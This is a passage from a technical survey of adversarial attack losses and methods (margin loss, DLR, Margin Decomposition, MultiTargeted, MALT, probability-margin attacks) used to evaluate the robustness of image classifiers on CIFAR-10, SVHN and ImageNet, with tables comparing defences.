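In this invented case, r₁ is 2 and r₂ is 6, so the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means the conflicts balance out.

The ratio is a warning sign, but it does not predict how far an attack will fall short. The defence MART had a higher ratio than Sense, yet switching from ordinary PGD to the attack that Ma and colleagues designed for imbalance lowered accuracy by only 4.3 points on MART, compared with 20.7 points on Sense. They explain that the ratio describes the gradients at the original image, and those gradients can change during the attack.

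A more direct test is to run the attack with each term of the margin loss separately. Ma and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 with the same step size for every loss. On a model with standard adversarial training, the full margin loss beat either term alone, as expected. On four other defences, raising the runner-up's logit alone beat the full margin loss. For one of these four models, they plotted the margin loss along the direction that lowers the correct class's logit. The loss stayed flat in that direction and rose sharply in the opposite one, so the attacker could succeed by raising the correct class's logit.

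### Margin Decomposition

The attack that Ma and colleagues built on this finding is called Margin Decomposition. A run of 100 steps works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. For the first 20 steps, raise the runner-up's logit and ignore the correct class. On every other restart, lower the correct class's logit instead and ignore the runner-up.
3. For the remaining 80 steps, maximise the full margin loss.
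4. Keep the point with the highest loss over all the restarts.

In each stage, the step size starts at twice the budget and shrinks smoothly to zero. The early steps in effect choose a starting point for an ordinary margin-loss attack. Against a defence called adversarial interpolation, the attack broke 45.18% of the test images. It broke 44.53% without the margin-loss stage and 43.17% with the margin-loss stage first.

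Ma and colleagues compared the Margin Decomposition attack with four existing untargeted attacks on 17 CIFAR-10 defences. Margin Decomposition lowered accuracy more than the best of the four on every defence, and by more than 2 points on six of them. They call these six susceptible to imbalanced gradients. The table gives the accuracy under attack.

| Defence | PGD, cross-entropy | Margin loss | Best of the four | Margin Decomposition |
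|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 73.12% | 50.85% | 45.07% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 69.56% | 44.89% | 42.16% |
| Bilateral training | 61.20% | 61.50% | 44.73% | 39.39% |
| Sense | 60.61% | 60.68% | 46.32% | 39.91% |
| MMA | 47.96% | 48.10% | 46.39% | 43.82% |
| JARN-AT1 | 19.36% | 50.15% | 19.36% | 17.32% |

On the first four defences, the margin loss did no better than cross-entropy and overstated robustness by 20 to 28 points. The best existing attack on all four was Output Diversified Initialization, which pushes the logits in a random direction for its first two steps.

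The 2-point threshold is arbitrary. The other 11 defences lost between 0.54 and 1.96 points, and the least affected "susceptible" defence lost 2.04, barely more than the top of that range.

Step size also complicates the comparison. The cross-entropy attack used fixed steps of 0.8/255, while Margin Decomposition starts with steps 20 times as large. Ma and colleagues found that large early steps made their attack clearly stronger, but the shortest first stage they tried was 5 steps, so it is unclear how much the large steps would achieve with the margin loss alone. The 20-step test of separate terms is better evidence for imbalance, because only the loss changed.

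More computing time did not solve the problem. On 1,000 images, Ma and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps from each of 100 random starts. Accuracy fell by only 1.8 points on adversarial interpolation, 3.9 on Sense and 4.5 on feature scattering. The misleading region in these models must be much wider than in the one-input example. Adding momentum raised accuracy on all three, probably because momentum keeps the attack moving in its initial direction.

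Changing the loss partway through a run is a remedy that takes less compute. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found the margin loss to be the most reliable single loss on average, although it did worse than cross-entropy on some models. Runs that switched between cross-entropy and the margin loss were always stronger than runs that used only one of them, and lowered robust accuracy by about one percentage point on average.

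### Label smoothing

Three of the six susceptible defences (adversarial interpolation, feature scattering and bilateral training) use label smoothing. Label smoothing lowers the correct class's probability in the training labels from the usual 1 and spreads the remainder over the wrong classes, so the model learns to treat the wrong classes alike. Ma and colleagues argue that this flattens the slopes of the wrong classes' logits, so the correct class's slope dominates.

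They checked this by training the same network with and without smoothing.

| Training | PGD | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing seemed to add 5.8 points of robustness to the adversarially trained network, but it added nothing under the stronger attack. It also raised the gradient imbalance ratio of both networks.

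The experiment shows that smoothing can inflate a robustness figure, but imbalance may not be the only reason. Smoothing encourages the wrong classes to have nearly equal logits, which spreads the gradient of cross-entropy, the loss PGD used here, over all of them. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the margin loss did just as badly on the three published defences. Nearly equal logits also affect the margin loss directly, because they make it hard to tell which wrong class is worth attacking.

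Ma and colleagues offer explanations for the remaining three defences but no comparable experiment. MMA and Sense stop altering a training image once it meets a set condition, which may even out the wrong classes much as smoothing does. JARN-AT1 makes the model's input gradients resemble natural images, which may shrink the slopes of the wrong classes.

### When the runner-up is the wrong class to attack

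At each step, the margin loss compares the correct class only with the wrong class that has the highest logit. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can fail in a linear model with one input and three classes. As the input moves right, one wrong class's logit gets closer to the correct class's but never exceeds it within the budget. As the input moves left, the other wrong class's logit rises above the correct class's. A random start in the right half of the range leads to the right-hand edge, where the attack fails. With two random starts, the attack succeeds 75% of the time. An attacker who targets each wrong class in turn always succeeds here.

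The margin loss can point an attack the wrong way even in a linear model, whereas imbalanced gradients involve curvature. In a linear model, each gap z_j − z_y is linear in the input, so the margin loss, which is the largest of these gaps, is convex. Gradient steps therefore never lower it, even if the runner-up class changes. But the loss can have several local maxima at the edge of the allowed perturbations, and the attack's starting point determines which one it reaches. Maximizing a single gap avoids this problem because its gradient is the same everywhere.

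In a curved network, a step can also lower the loss, and the runner-up class may switch back and forth so that later steps undo earlier ones. But changes in the runner-up are not always harmful. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) treats variation in the attacked class as useful exploration and tries to increase it.

Gowal and colleagues propose a remedy called MultiTargeted, in which each restart picks one wrong class t and maximises z_t − z_y throughout the run. BETA, a later attack by Robey and colleagues, uses the same loss for each wrong class. If the model is linear within the budget and the budget is convex, one restart per wrong class is certain to find the best attack, because the largest margin within the budget is the maximum of one of these linear differences.

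Gowal and colleagues tested PGD on a million random linear classifiers with three classes and one input. Where a successful attack existed, PGD with two random starts found one 96.16% of the time. This fell to 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes was within reach. With more classes, PGD also did worse as fewer of them were within reach. The problem is therefore likely to be worst for good defences, which leave few classes within reach.

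They then compared the two attacks on real networks, giving both the same number of gradient steps and tuning PGD separately for each model. The figures are accuracies under attack.

| Model | Gradient steps per image | Tuned PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 180,000 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 180,000 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 1,800,000 | 88.21% | 88.43% |

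On Mądry et al.'s CIFAR-10 model, MultiTargeted with one start per class was stronger than PGD with hundreds of starts. On ImageNet, it was stronger than PGD on all three models tested, even when it targeted only the top two classes. Under PGD, a network with denoising layers looked more robust than the same network without them, but under MultiTargeted the two were about equally robust.

The result was reversed on MNIST, which Gowal and colleagues link to curvature. They collected the gradients of all the logits at 100 random points around each test image. The gradients varied little on the CIFAR-10 models, so these models are close to linear within the perturbation budget, but they varied much more on the MNIST model. A curved model has many local peaks for each class, so extra starting points may help more than extra targets. Results on a smaller, more nearly linear MNIST network support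 this, since MultiTargeted worked better there for the same effort.

### Targeted and untargeted DLR attacks

The DLR loss also uses the current runner-up class, so dividing the margin does not prevent an attack from choosing a poor target class. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the targeted attack with nine fixed target classes lowered accuracy more than the untargeted attack with five random starts on 35 of 36 models outside MNIST. The largest gap was on Sense, a defence by Jungeum Kim and Xiao Wang, where accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. The exception was a model whose outputs jump abruptly as the input changes, where accuracy was 31.27% under the untargeted attack and 32.34% under the targeted one.

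On MNIST, the targeted attack did worse on six of nine models, by 0.09 to 1.41 points. It did better on two and tied on one. This agrees with Gowal and colleagues' earlier MNIST results.

The targeted attack's extra runs probably explain little of its advantage. When Gowal and colleagues equalised the number of steps on CIFAR-10, fixed targets still worked better, and further random starts had almost stopped helping. Evaluators still run the targeted version as part of AutoAttack, as in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

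The six largest gaps in this comparison, from 6.7 to 12.5 points, are all on models from defences that Ma and colleagues call imbalanced. The two problems therefore tend to occur together, and it is hard to tell which weakened a given attack. Ma and colleagues also attacked the six defences one class at a time, with 100 steps per class.

| Defence | Plain gap | Targeted DLR | Targeted Margin Decomposition |
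|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 66.30% | 37.53% | 37.54% |
| Feature scattering | 43.37% | 37.29% | 36.72% |
| Bilateral training | 57.51% | 38.55% | 37.03% |
| Sense | 48.40% | 35.94% | 34.87% |
| MMA | 42.74% | 41.72% | 41.45% |
| JARN-AT1 | 17.10% | 16.58% | 16.63% |

On the adversarial interpolation defence, choosing the target class in advance lowered accuracy under Margin Decomposition from 45.07% to 37.54%, so the untargeted version had often aimed at the wrong class. A targeted attack on the plain margin loss still left accuracy at 66.30%, so fixing the target was not enough by itself. The targeted DLR attack matched Margin Decomposition without separating the margin's two terms. Both attacks begin with steps of twice the perturbation budget, while the attack on the plain margin loss used small fixed steps, so step size may explain much of the difference.

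Margin Decomposition's advantage nearly vanished once every attack tried all nine classes. It beat the better of the other two attacks by more than 0.3 points on only three of the 17 defences. The ensemble that Ma and colleagues built around their attack gave results within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's on every defence. Imbalanced gradients are thus a serious problem for someone who relies on one untargeted attack, but a much smaller one for someone who runs AutoAttack.

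### Choosing a few targets

To save computation, the minimum-margin attack of Gao and colleagues tries only the three or five wrong classes with the highest probability on the original image. It starts with the most probable and stops at the first success. For each class, it maximises the plain gap between logits and adjusts its step size as APGD does.

The next table gives the accuracy of adversarially trained networks and the running time in seconds. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. The AutoAttack results include its targeted attacks.

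| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin loss, 20 steps | 49.95% (62 s) | 25.60% (64 s) | 54.50% (164 s) |
| Minimum margin, 3 targets, 20 steps | 46.69% (126 s) | 22.98% (91 s) | 49.15% (332 s) |
| Minimum margin, 5 targets, 20 steps | 46.34% (182 s) | 22.72% (137 s) | 48.69% (587 s) |
| Minimum margin, 9 targets, 100 steps | 46.11% (1,421 s) | 22.53% (746 s) | 47.29% (4,431 s) |
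| AutoAttack | 46.12% (5,970 s) | 22.53% (2,967 s) | 47.36% (25,116 s) |

With three targets, the attack came within 0.6 points of AutoAttack on the two CIFAR datasets and took 2% to 3% as long. On SVHN it was 1.8 points short, which is too much for a final evaluation but may be acceptable for tracking a model during training. With nine targets and 100 steps, it matched or slightly beat AutoAttack on all three datasets in about a quarter of the time or less.

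The ranking can be misleading, because the probabilities on the original image do not show which classes become reachable once the image is changed. Gao and colleagues also tried ranking the classes after attacking the image with 20 steps of PGD. In a version of the attack with fixed steps, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.23% with three targets from the original ranking, 47.92% with three from the new ranking and 47.81% with all nine. The new ranking closed about three quarters of the gap between using three targets and using all nine. They call the improvement limited and recommend the original ranking, which needs no extra computation.

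### Ranking targets by distance

A class with a low logit can still be easy to reach if its logit rises quickly. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, therefore rank the classes by an estimate of how far the image must move:

distance to class j ≈ (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖

The numerator is the gap the attacker must close, and the denominator is the rate at which the gap closes in the best direction. If the logits are (5, 3, 1, 0) and class 1 is correct, the gap is 2 to class 2 and 4 to class 3. Suppose the first gap closes at a rate of 1 and the second at a rate of 4. Class 2 is then 2 units away and class 3 only 1 unit away, although class 3 has the lower logit.

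For a linear model, the estimate is exact under straight-line distance, but Melamed and colleagues ran their experiments with l-infinity budgets. For these, the exact linear answer would divide by the sum of the absolute slopes, so a different norm might give a better ranking. They argue that networks are close enough to linear over such short distances for the ranking to hold. They prove a version of this for simple two-layer networks and show that a linear approximation follows the logits of large robust networks fairly well during an attack. The approximation was less accurate on one image that AutoAttack had failed to break.

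MALT takes the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, computes the distance estimate for each, and runs APGD on the targeted DLR loss against the nine with the smallest estimates. On two ImageNet images that AutoAttack could not break, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th- and 52nd-highest logits. AutoAttack doesn't try these classes because it targets only the nine with the highest logits.

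Such images are rare. Across five ImageNet models, MALT lowered robust accuracy by 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, or one to three images out of 5,000. On four CIFAR-100 models, the difference was at most 0.07 points, or seven images out of 10,000. Melamed and colleagues report that MALT also broke every image that AutoAttack broke. Raising the number of ranked classes from 100 to 1,000 made no difference on the ImageNet model they tried.

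MALT ran about five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet and about 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100. For an image that survives every attack, Melamed and colleagues count 1,900 passes through the network for MALT and 9,727 for AutoAttack. MALT is faster because it leaves out the other attacks in the ensemble, not because of its ranking. Square Attack takes 5,000 passes and FAB takes 2,727, while AutoAttack's targeted DLR attack takes 1,800, slightly fewer than MALT. In Croce and Hein's tests, the targeted DLR attack alone came within 0.1 points of the full ensemble on both CIFAR-100 models and on the ImageNet model with an l-infinity budget. On CIFAR-10, the ranking cannot add any targets because AutoAttack already aims at all nine wrong classes.

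## Which loss finds the most adversarial examples for the same effort?

Against ordinary adversarially trained models, the margin loss leaves robust accuracy about two percentage points lower on average than cross-entropy does. No loss is strongest on every model. A fair test must change only the loss, because an attack with more steps, more starting points or a better step size will usually find more adversarial examples whatever loss it uses.

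### The 2020 baseline

Croce and Hein ran APGD on 43 l-infinity models, with 100 iterations and five random starts for every loss. Average accuracy fell to 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with the DLR loss.

These averages overstate the differences on a typical model. The gap between cross-entropy and the margin loss totals about 195 points over the 43 models, but three defences account for 148 of those points. On the other 40 models, the gap averages only 1.2 points. The DLR loss leads the margin loss only because of three other defences, and without them the margin loss would be ahead by about 0.4 points.

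The ranking of the losses differs from model to model among ordinary CIFAR-10 models. The table gives Croce and Hein's results for models by Carmon, Rice, Engstrom, Alayrac and their colleagues.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 61.47% | 60.48% | 60.64% |
| Rice | 56.76% | 55.07% | 55.72% |
| Engstrom | 51.52% | 51.94% | 52.65% |
| Alayrac | 59.86% | 61.13% | 62.03% |

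DLR is still the safer of the two margin-based losses against an unfamiliar defence, because the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and at most 5 points better.

On the six models with l2 (straight-line distance) budgets, the three losses differed only slightly. All six models were also fairly robust to AutoAttack, so the choice of models may partly explain the small differences.

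Cross-entropy did best against randomised defences, which can classify the same image differently from one run to the next. Croce and Hein compared it with the untargeted DLR loss in nine such cases, using the same settings for both. Cross-entropy left accuracy lower every time, by 0.6 to 5.4 points. With these defences, the next random draw can put an image that is just past the decision boundary back on the correct side. Cross-entropy keeps lowering the correct class's probability after the model errs, which makes the error more stable.

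The DLR loss is a less reliable guide to whether an image will stay misclassified under noise. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 3 on two altered images, and the wrong classes have logits of 3.1, 2.9 and 0 on the first and 5, 1 and 0 on the second. The DLR loss is 0.5 on both, although noise could easily undo only the first error. Cross-entropy is 1.12 on the first image and 2.15 on the second. The margin loss would also be higher on the second image, but Croce and Hein give no margin-loss results for these defences.

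### Single losses on newer models

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* compared the same three losses on 25 models trained to resist l-infinity attacks. Every run started from the original image and took 100 PGD steps, each a quarter of the perturbation budget. The margin loss gave the lowest accuracy on 22 models, cross-entropy on two and DLR on none, and the margin loss and cross-entropy tied on one. Accuracy averaged 1.7 points higher under cross-entropy than under the margin loss, and 0.4 points higher under DLR. The gap for cross-entropy varied widely. On one model it left accuracy at 66.67%, compared with 60.40% for the margin loss, while on another it left accuracy 1.2 points lower than the margin loss did.

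A later comparison adds the probability margin. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* tested four losses on 29 highly ranked RobustBench models, using 100 steps of PGD and then 100 steps of APGD. The table shows four of the PGD results. (WideResNet, ConvNeXt and Swin are network designs.)

| Model | Cross-entropy | DLR | Margin loss | Probability margin |
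|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 70.31% | 68.31% | 68.22% | 68.10% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 38.39% | 36.20% | 36.19% | 35.61% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 58.42% | 59.17% | 58.63% | 57.24% |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | 57.26% | 56.69% | 56.28% | 54.93% |

The probability margin gave the lowest accuracy on all 29 models, under both PGD and APGD. Under PGD, its average lead over the best of the other three losses was 0.25 points on CIFAR-10, 0.47 on CIFAR-100 and 1.31 on ImageNet. The lead may grow because ImageNet's 1,000 classes give the plain margin loss more chances to target the wrong runner-up class. But the ImageNet models also use newer designs, so the number of classes isn't the only difference.

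The usual ranking of the older losses does not hold on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, cross-entropy found fewer adversarial examples than DLR and the margin loss on every model. On ImageNet under PGD, it found more than DLR on eight of the 11 models and more than the margin loss on three.

### A better search narrows the gap

The same paper builds the probability margin into a full attack, the Probability Margin Attack (PMA). PMA follows the two-stage procedure of Margin Decomposition, using probabilities instead of logits and running 25 of its 100 steps in the first stage.

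Comparing the two attacks therefore isolates the effect of the loss. PMA left accuracy slightly lower on all 29 models. On ImageNet, the probability margin beat the ordinary margin loss by an average of 1.35 points under plain PGD, but by only 0.27 points with the two-stage procedure. A better search evidently finds many of the images that a weaker loss would otherwise miss.

PMA alone matched or beat AutoAttack on three of ten CIFAR-10 models in about 3% of the time. Combining PMA with targeted APGD reduced accuracy by 0.02 to 0.15 points more than AutoAttack on all 29 models, in a quarter of the time. Part of the time saved comes from leaving out FAB and Square Attack.

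The paper also ran 17 attacks in sequence on the ten CIFAR-10 models and counted an image as broken if any attack succeeded. This took far more computation than a single attack, but it indicates how many adversarial examples AutoAttack misses. Accuracy fell 0.07 to 0.18 points below AutoAttack's on nine models and 0.99 points below it on the tenth, which mixes classifiers.

### A million images

The paper's larger test used a million images from Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, to attack five ImageNet models. These images have no ImageNet labels, so an attack succeeds if it changes the model's original answer. By this measure, the models kept their answer on more than 59% of the ImageNet test images but on fewer than 19% of the web images.

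The paper presents this as evidence of a gap between small and large evaluations, but the number of images cannot explain such a fall, because a random sample of 10,000 web images would give nearly the same percentage as the full million. The kind of image is a more likely cause. Many web images show nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the model's original prediction may be nearly arbitrary and easy to change.

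The choice of loss still mattered on these images. On a sample of 10,000, with 100 PGD steps for every loss, the share of unchanged answers was 1.8 to 11.1 percentage points lower with the probability margin than with cross-entropy. On the full million, the share was 3.56 to 11.86 points lower with PMA than with PGD using cross-entropy, but PMA also uses different step sizes and two stages. AutoAttack would have taken months on the full set. On the sample, it gave a share 0.1 to 0.8 points lower than PMA did.

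### Switching losses during the attack

An attacker can also use two losses in one run. The 2022 paper on alternating objectives split its 100 steps into equal stages and kept the step size fixed. On CIFAR-10, 50 steps of cross-entropy followed by 50 of the margin loss left accuracy 1.05 points lower, on average, than 100 steps of the better loss alone. Switching mid-run from the margin loss to DLR gained almost nothing, probably because the two losses are similar.

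Most of this gain remains even when the second stage does not continue from the first. The paper also ran the two losses separately for 50 steps each, both from the original image, and counted an image as broken if either run succeeded. This achieved about three quarters of the average gain. Adding the two losses with fixed weights helped much less, and on some models did slightly worse than the better loss alone.

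When an attack uses two losses in sequence, their order also matters. Starting with cross-entropy beat starting with the margin loss or DLR on all 15 CIFAR-10 models, by an average of half a point for DLR. Even the worse order beat using either loss alone.

The paper suggests that Margin Decomposition and GAMA may succeed because they change their loss partway through, rather than for the reasons their inventors gave. It tested a three-stage attack with cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR, using the step-size schedule of whichever attack it was compared with. With one run each, the three-stage attack beat GAMA on 11 of 15 models and tied on two, and it beat Margin Decomposition on 13. These results are consistent with the paper's explanation but don't show that it is correct.

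*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) moved the switch to the start of APGD. Its hybrid uses cross-entropy for the gradient that APGD computes before its main loop, and untargeted DLR afterwards. The next table compares losses on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28-10 from the earlier table. All the untargeted attacks used 100 steps of APGD and one start. The margin and probability-margin figures come from the 29-model comparison. Its cross-entropy and DLR results on this network are within 0.1 points of Al-Najjar and Jelasity's.

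| Loss | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.28% |
| DLR first, then cross-entropy | 69.55% |
| DLR | 68.23% |
| Margin loss | 68.18% |
| Probability margin | 68.00% |
| Cross-entropy first, then DLR | 67.67% |
| Cross-entropy first, then DLR, with stabilisation | 67.44% |
| Targeted DLR, nine classes | 67.29% |

The stabilised hybrid came within 0.15 points of the targeted attack in about a seventh of the time (275 seconds compared with 1,938). Across 12 models, accuracy was 0.18 to 1.10 points lower under the hybrid than under plain DLR. With stabilisation, the hybrid came within 0.2 points of the targeted attack on every model except one trained on SVHN, where the gap was 0.70.

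One early gradient has such an effect because APGD's first step is twice the budget, which pushes almost every colour value to one end of its permitted range. The first gradient therefore determines the corner of the cube of permitted values from which the search continues. A change in APGD's restarts could also account for some of the gain. These restarts depend on which point had the highest loss, but cross-entropy and DLR values are on different scales, and Al-Najjar and Jelasity don't explain how the hybrid compares them.

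The main loop starts with the stabilisation step. At each iteration, the attack finds the class with the tenth-highest logit for each image and maximises the negative of the targeted DLR loss for that class, which pushes the image away from it. The attack also tracks the share of images in the batch whose tenth-ranked class stays the same from one iteration to the next. When this share rises by more than the average size of its earlier changes, the attack switches to ordinary DLR. Later batches switch at the same iteration.

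Al-Najjar and Jelasity offer only experimental evidence for pushing an image away from a class that has no chance of winning, but the gradient suggests why it helps. When the target is low-ranked, the negative of the targeted DLR loss at first weakens the correct class and strengthens middle-ranked ones. This gives the main attack more classes it could change the prediction to.

The same experiments give better evidence about l2 budgets than the six models from 2020, because they compare CIFAR-10 networks of the same two designs, from the same training paper, under both norms. The gap between cross-entropy and DLR was about 2 points under l-infinity and about 0.5 points under l2, so the smaller effect under l2 is not just due to which models Croce and Hein chose.

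### Losses written by a search program

*Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search* (Xia, Li and Li, 2021) uses a program to search for a loss function. The program builds formulas from the logits, the correct label, the numbers 0 and 1, and twelve operations such as addition, exponentials and the softmax. It evolves a population of 100 formulas over 50 generations. It scores each formula by the share of 1,000 images that the model misclassifies after ten steps of PGD, then recombines and randomly changes the better formulas.

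Xia and colleagues searched for a loss formula separately on each of ten models, then ran 100 steps of PGD with the best formula for each. Accuracy was 0.22 to 1.61 points lower than with the best standard loss under PGD or APGD. The comparison isn't at equal effort, though, because scoring 5,000 formulas takes about 50 million gradient steps per model, roughly 50 times as many as the final attack on 10,000 test images.

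A fairer test is to use the formulas on models that played no part in the search. Xia and colleagues simplified five of them and tried them on seven such models, where they beat the standard losses by 0.8 to 2.4 points. One of the five is

Σⱼ exp( 10 · pⱼ / p_max )

where p_max is the highest probability and the sum runs over all the classes. While the model is right, p_max belongs to the correct class, and the loss rises as the other classes catch up. For the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), the runner-up gets 95% of the weight among the wrong classes, compared with 84% under cross-entropy and 100% under the margin loss. If the logits are (3.1, 3, 1, 0), the runner-up gets practically all of it, while cross-entropy still gives it 84%.

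The formula doesn't include the correct label. Once a wrong class has the highest score, the loss favors closing the gap with the correct class again, so the attacker has to save a misclassified image as soon as one appears.

Several of the stronger methods use information from many classes at first, then concentrate on the runner-up class near the decision boundary. The probability margin does this through its formula, and the hybrid by switching losses. This may be part of why they work, but it can't be the whole explanation, because switching in the opposite order also beats a single loss.

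### Several losses at once

Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MOS-Attack*, maximise eight losses together. Four are hand-made (cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR and a boosted form of cross-entropy), and four come from the search of Xia and colleagues. The attack alters K copies of each image and maximises

min over losses i of ( max over copies k of Lᵢ(xₖ) )

It scores each loss by its highest value across the K copies, then tries to raise the lowest score. Smooth approximations replace the minimum and maximum so that the gradient doesn't change abruptly. With K = 1, all eight losses share a single copy.

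Guo and colleagues give the losses equal weights, but their scales differ. For the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), the margin loss is −2, DLR is −0.5 and cross-entropy is 0.149. If these were the only three losses and the smoothing parameter were 1, the margin loss would get 75% of the weight in the gradient just because its value is the lowest. Rescaling the logits would change these shares.

MOS-Attack was compared with ordinary APGD on 17 models, with 50 iterations for each attack. The figures below are for the WideResNet-28-10 from the previous tables.

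| Attack | Gradient steps per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 50 | 70.28% |
| MOS-Attack, one copy | 50 | 67.75% |
| MOS-Attack, five copies | 250 | 67.51% |
| Eight APGD runs, one per loss | 400 | 67.56% |

The one-copy attack came within half a point of the eight separate runs on all 17 models, using an eighth of the gradient steps. The losses rarely conflict, which helps explain the small gap. On CIFAR-10, 61.3% of the adversarial examples that Guo and colleagues analysed scored highly on all eight losses.

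The benefit seems to come more from the searched losses than from combining losses. Guo and colleagues also tried sets of three losses on four networks. On one large CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 68.57% with cross-entropy alone, 68.81% with cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR together, and 66.49% with three searched losses. On all four networks, the three standard losses together left accuracy 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than cross-entropy alone, which makes them the weaker attack. The weighted sums in the 2022 paper were also disappointing, so standard losses appear to work better one after another than at the same time.

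### No loss wins everywhere

No single searched loss is strongest on every model either. In the separate runs of Guo and colleagues, the strongest loss for each model was one of the four searched losses, but which one varied. One was strongest on eight models, another on seven, and the remaining two on one each.

The probability margin has the best record of any single loss. It came first on all 29 models in its comparison, but those models were all trained to resist attacks. It can fail badly on an ordinary, confident network, as it did in Carlini and Wagner's tests.

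The choice of loss matters most when an evaluator runs a single untargeted attack. Al-Najjar and Jelasity paired each untargeted attack with the targeted DLR attack and counted an image as broken if either succeeded. Changing the untargeted loss then shifted accuracy by at most 0.12 points on any of the 12 models, compared with up to 6 points when the untargeted attack ran alone.

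## Which defences looked robust because of the loss used against them?

At least five published CIFAR-10 models look 11 to 31 points more robust when an attack uses cross-entropy than when the same attack uses the untargeted DLR loss. Researchers have since found similar cases among reweighted training methods, text classifiers and models trained without adversarial examples. But robust accuracy can also fall because an evaluator takes larger steps, fixes the target classes or adds a different kind of attack, and in several well-known cases the loss explained little of the drop.

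### Separating the loss from the targets

Croce and Hein ran APGD with several losses on the same models, so their figures show roughly how much each change contributed. The table covers eight CIFAR-10 models attacked with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The published figures come from the papers that introduced the defences. The untargeted attacks used five random starts, and the targeted attack used nine target classes.

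| Defence | Published | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Untargeted DLR | Targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 69.36% | 64.4% | 49.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral training, model A | 66.9% | 67.77% | 63.8% | 36.58% | 29.73% | 26.93% |
| Bilateral training, model B | 58.6% | 57.19% | 54.7% | 40.33% | 33.61% | 29.35% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 62.03% | 51.6% | 48.96% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
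| Sense | 57.23% | 54.80% | 53.0% | 48.41% | 35.93% | 34.22% |
| Pang, adversarially trained | 55.0% | 55.91% | 44.1% | 44.56% | 43.50% | 43.48% |
| Pang, ordinary training | 31.4% | 85.58% | 0.1% | 0.49% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| MMA | 47.18% | 49.36% | 50.3% | 50.26% | 41.74% | 41.44% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the untargeted DLR loss lowered the accuracy of Zhang and Xu's adversarial interpolation defence by 20.0 points. Fixing the target classes lowered it by another 11.9 points, and the rest of AutoAttack lowered it by 1.1 more. For model A from Wang and Zhang's bilateral training, the same three changes lowered accuracy by 31.2, 6.9 and 2.8 points. For Sense, fixing the targets lowered accuracy about twice as much as changing the loss. For MMA, the untargeted DLR loss was slightly weaker than cross-entropy, and the whole improvement in the attack came from fixing the targets.

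These shares depend on the order of the changes. Croce and Hein didn't run a targeted cross-entropy attack, so we don't know how much fixed targets would have achieved without the new loss.

For seven of the eight models, the published figure is within 2.5 points of the result for APGD with cross-entropy. The original evaluations therefore seem to have been about as strong as a good cross-entropy attack, and a better search with the same loss would not have exposed the problem.

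### Why cross-entropy failed on these models

Constant rescaling doesn't misdirect the margin loss, so the margin-loss column helps to separate problems of scale from other problems.

Scale probably explains why the two models by Tianyu Pang and colleagues looked robust. Their defence replaces cross-entropy during training with a loss that pulls each image's features towards a fixed centre for its class. On the version without adversarial training, APGD and six hand-set versions of PGD with cross-entropy all left between 85.58% and 86.23% of images correctly classified. The margin loss left about 0.1%. Changing the step size made almost no difference to the cross-entropy attacks, just as on the model of Atzmon and colleagues, where the gradient had rounded to zero. Pang and colleagues had published 31.4%, so they evidently used a stronger attack than these cross-entropy ones. Even so, every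 image that the model still classified correctly under their attack had an adversarial example within the budget.

The adversarially trained version is the clearest case of a loss changing a ranking. Its published accuracy was 55.0%, 8 points above that of the standard model from Mądry's group. The margin loss and the DLR loss each reduced it to about 44%, and fixing the targets lowered it by only one more point. Under AutoAttack its accuracy was 43.48%, slightly below the standard model's 44.04%.

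Constant rescaling can't explain the results for adversarial interpolation and bilateral training, where the margin loss did only 2 to 5 points better than cross-entropy. Ma and colleagues attribute the results to imbalanced gradients, which label smoothing seems to make more likely in these defences. A scale that varies from image to image could also contribute, since it affects the margin loss but not the DLR loss.

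The advantage of the DLR loss on these models also depends on the step size. The next table shows the accuracy of model B from bilateral training under PGD without momentum, again with 100 iterations and five starts.

| Step size | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the budget | 61.92% | 59.93% | 61.40% |
| One quarter of the budget | 60.61% | 58.42% | 53.79% |
| Twice the budget | 54.96% | 52.56% | 38.23% |

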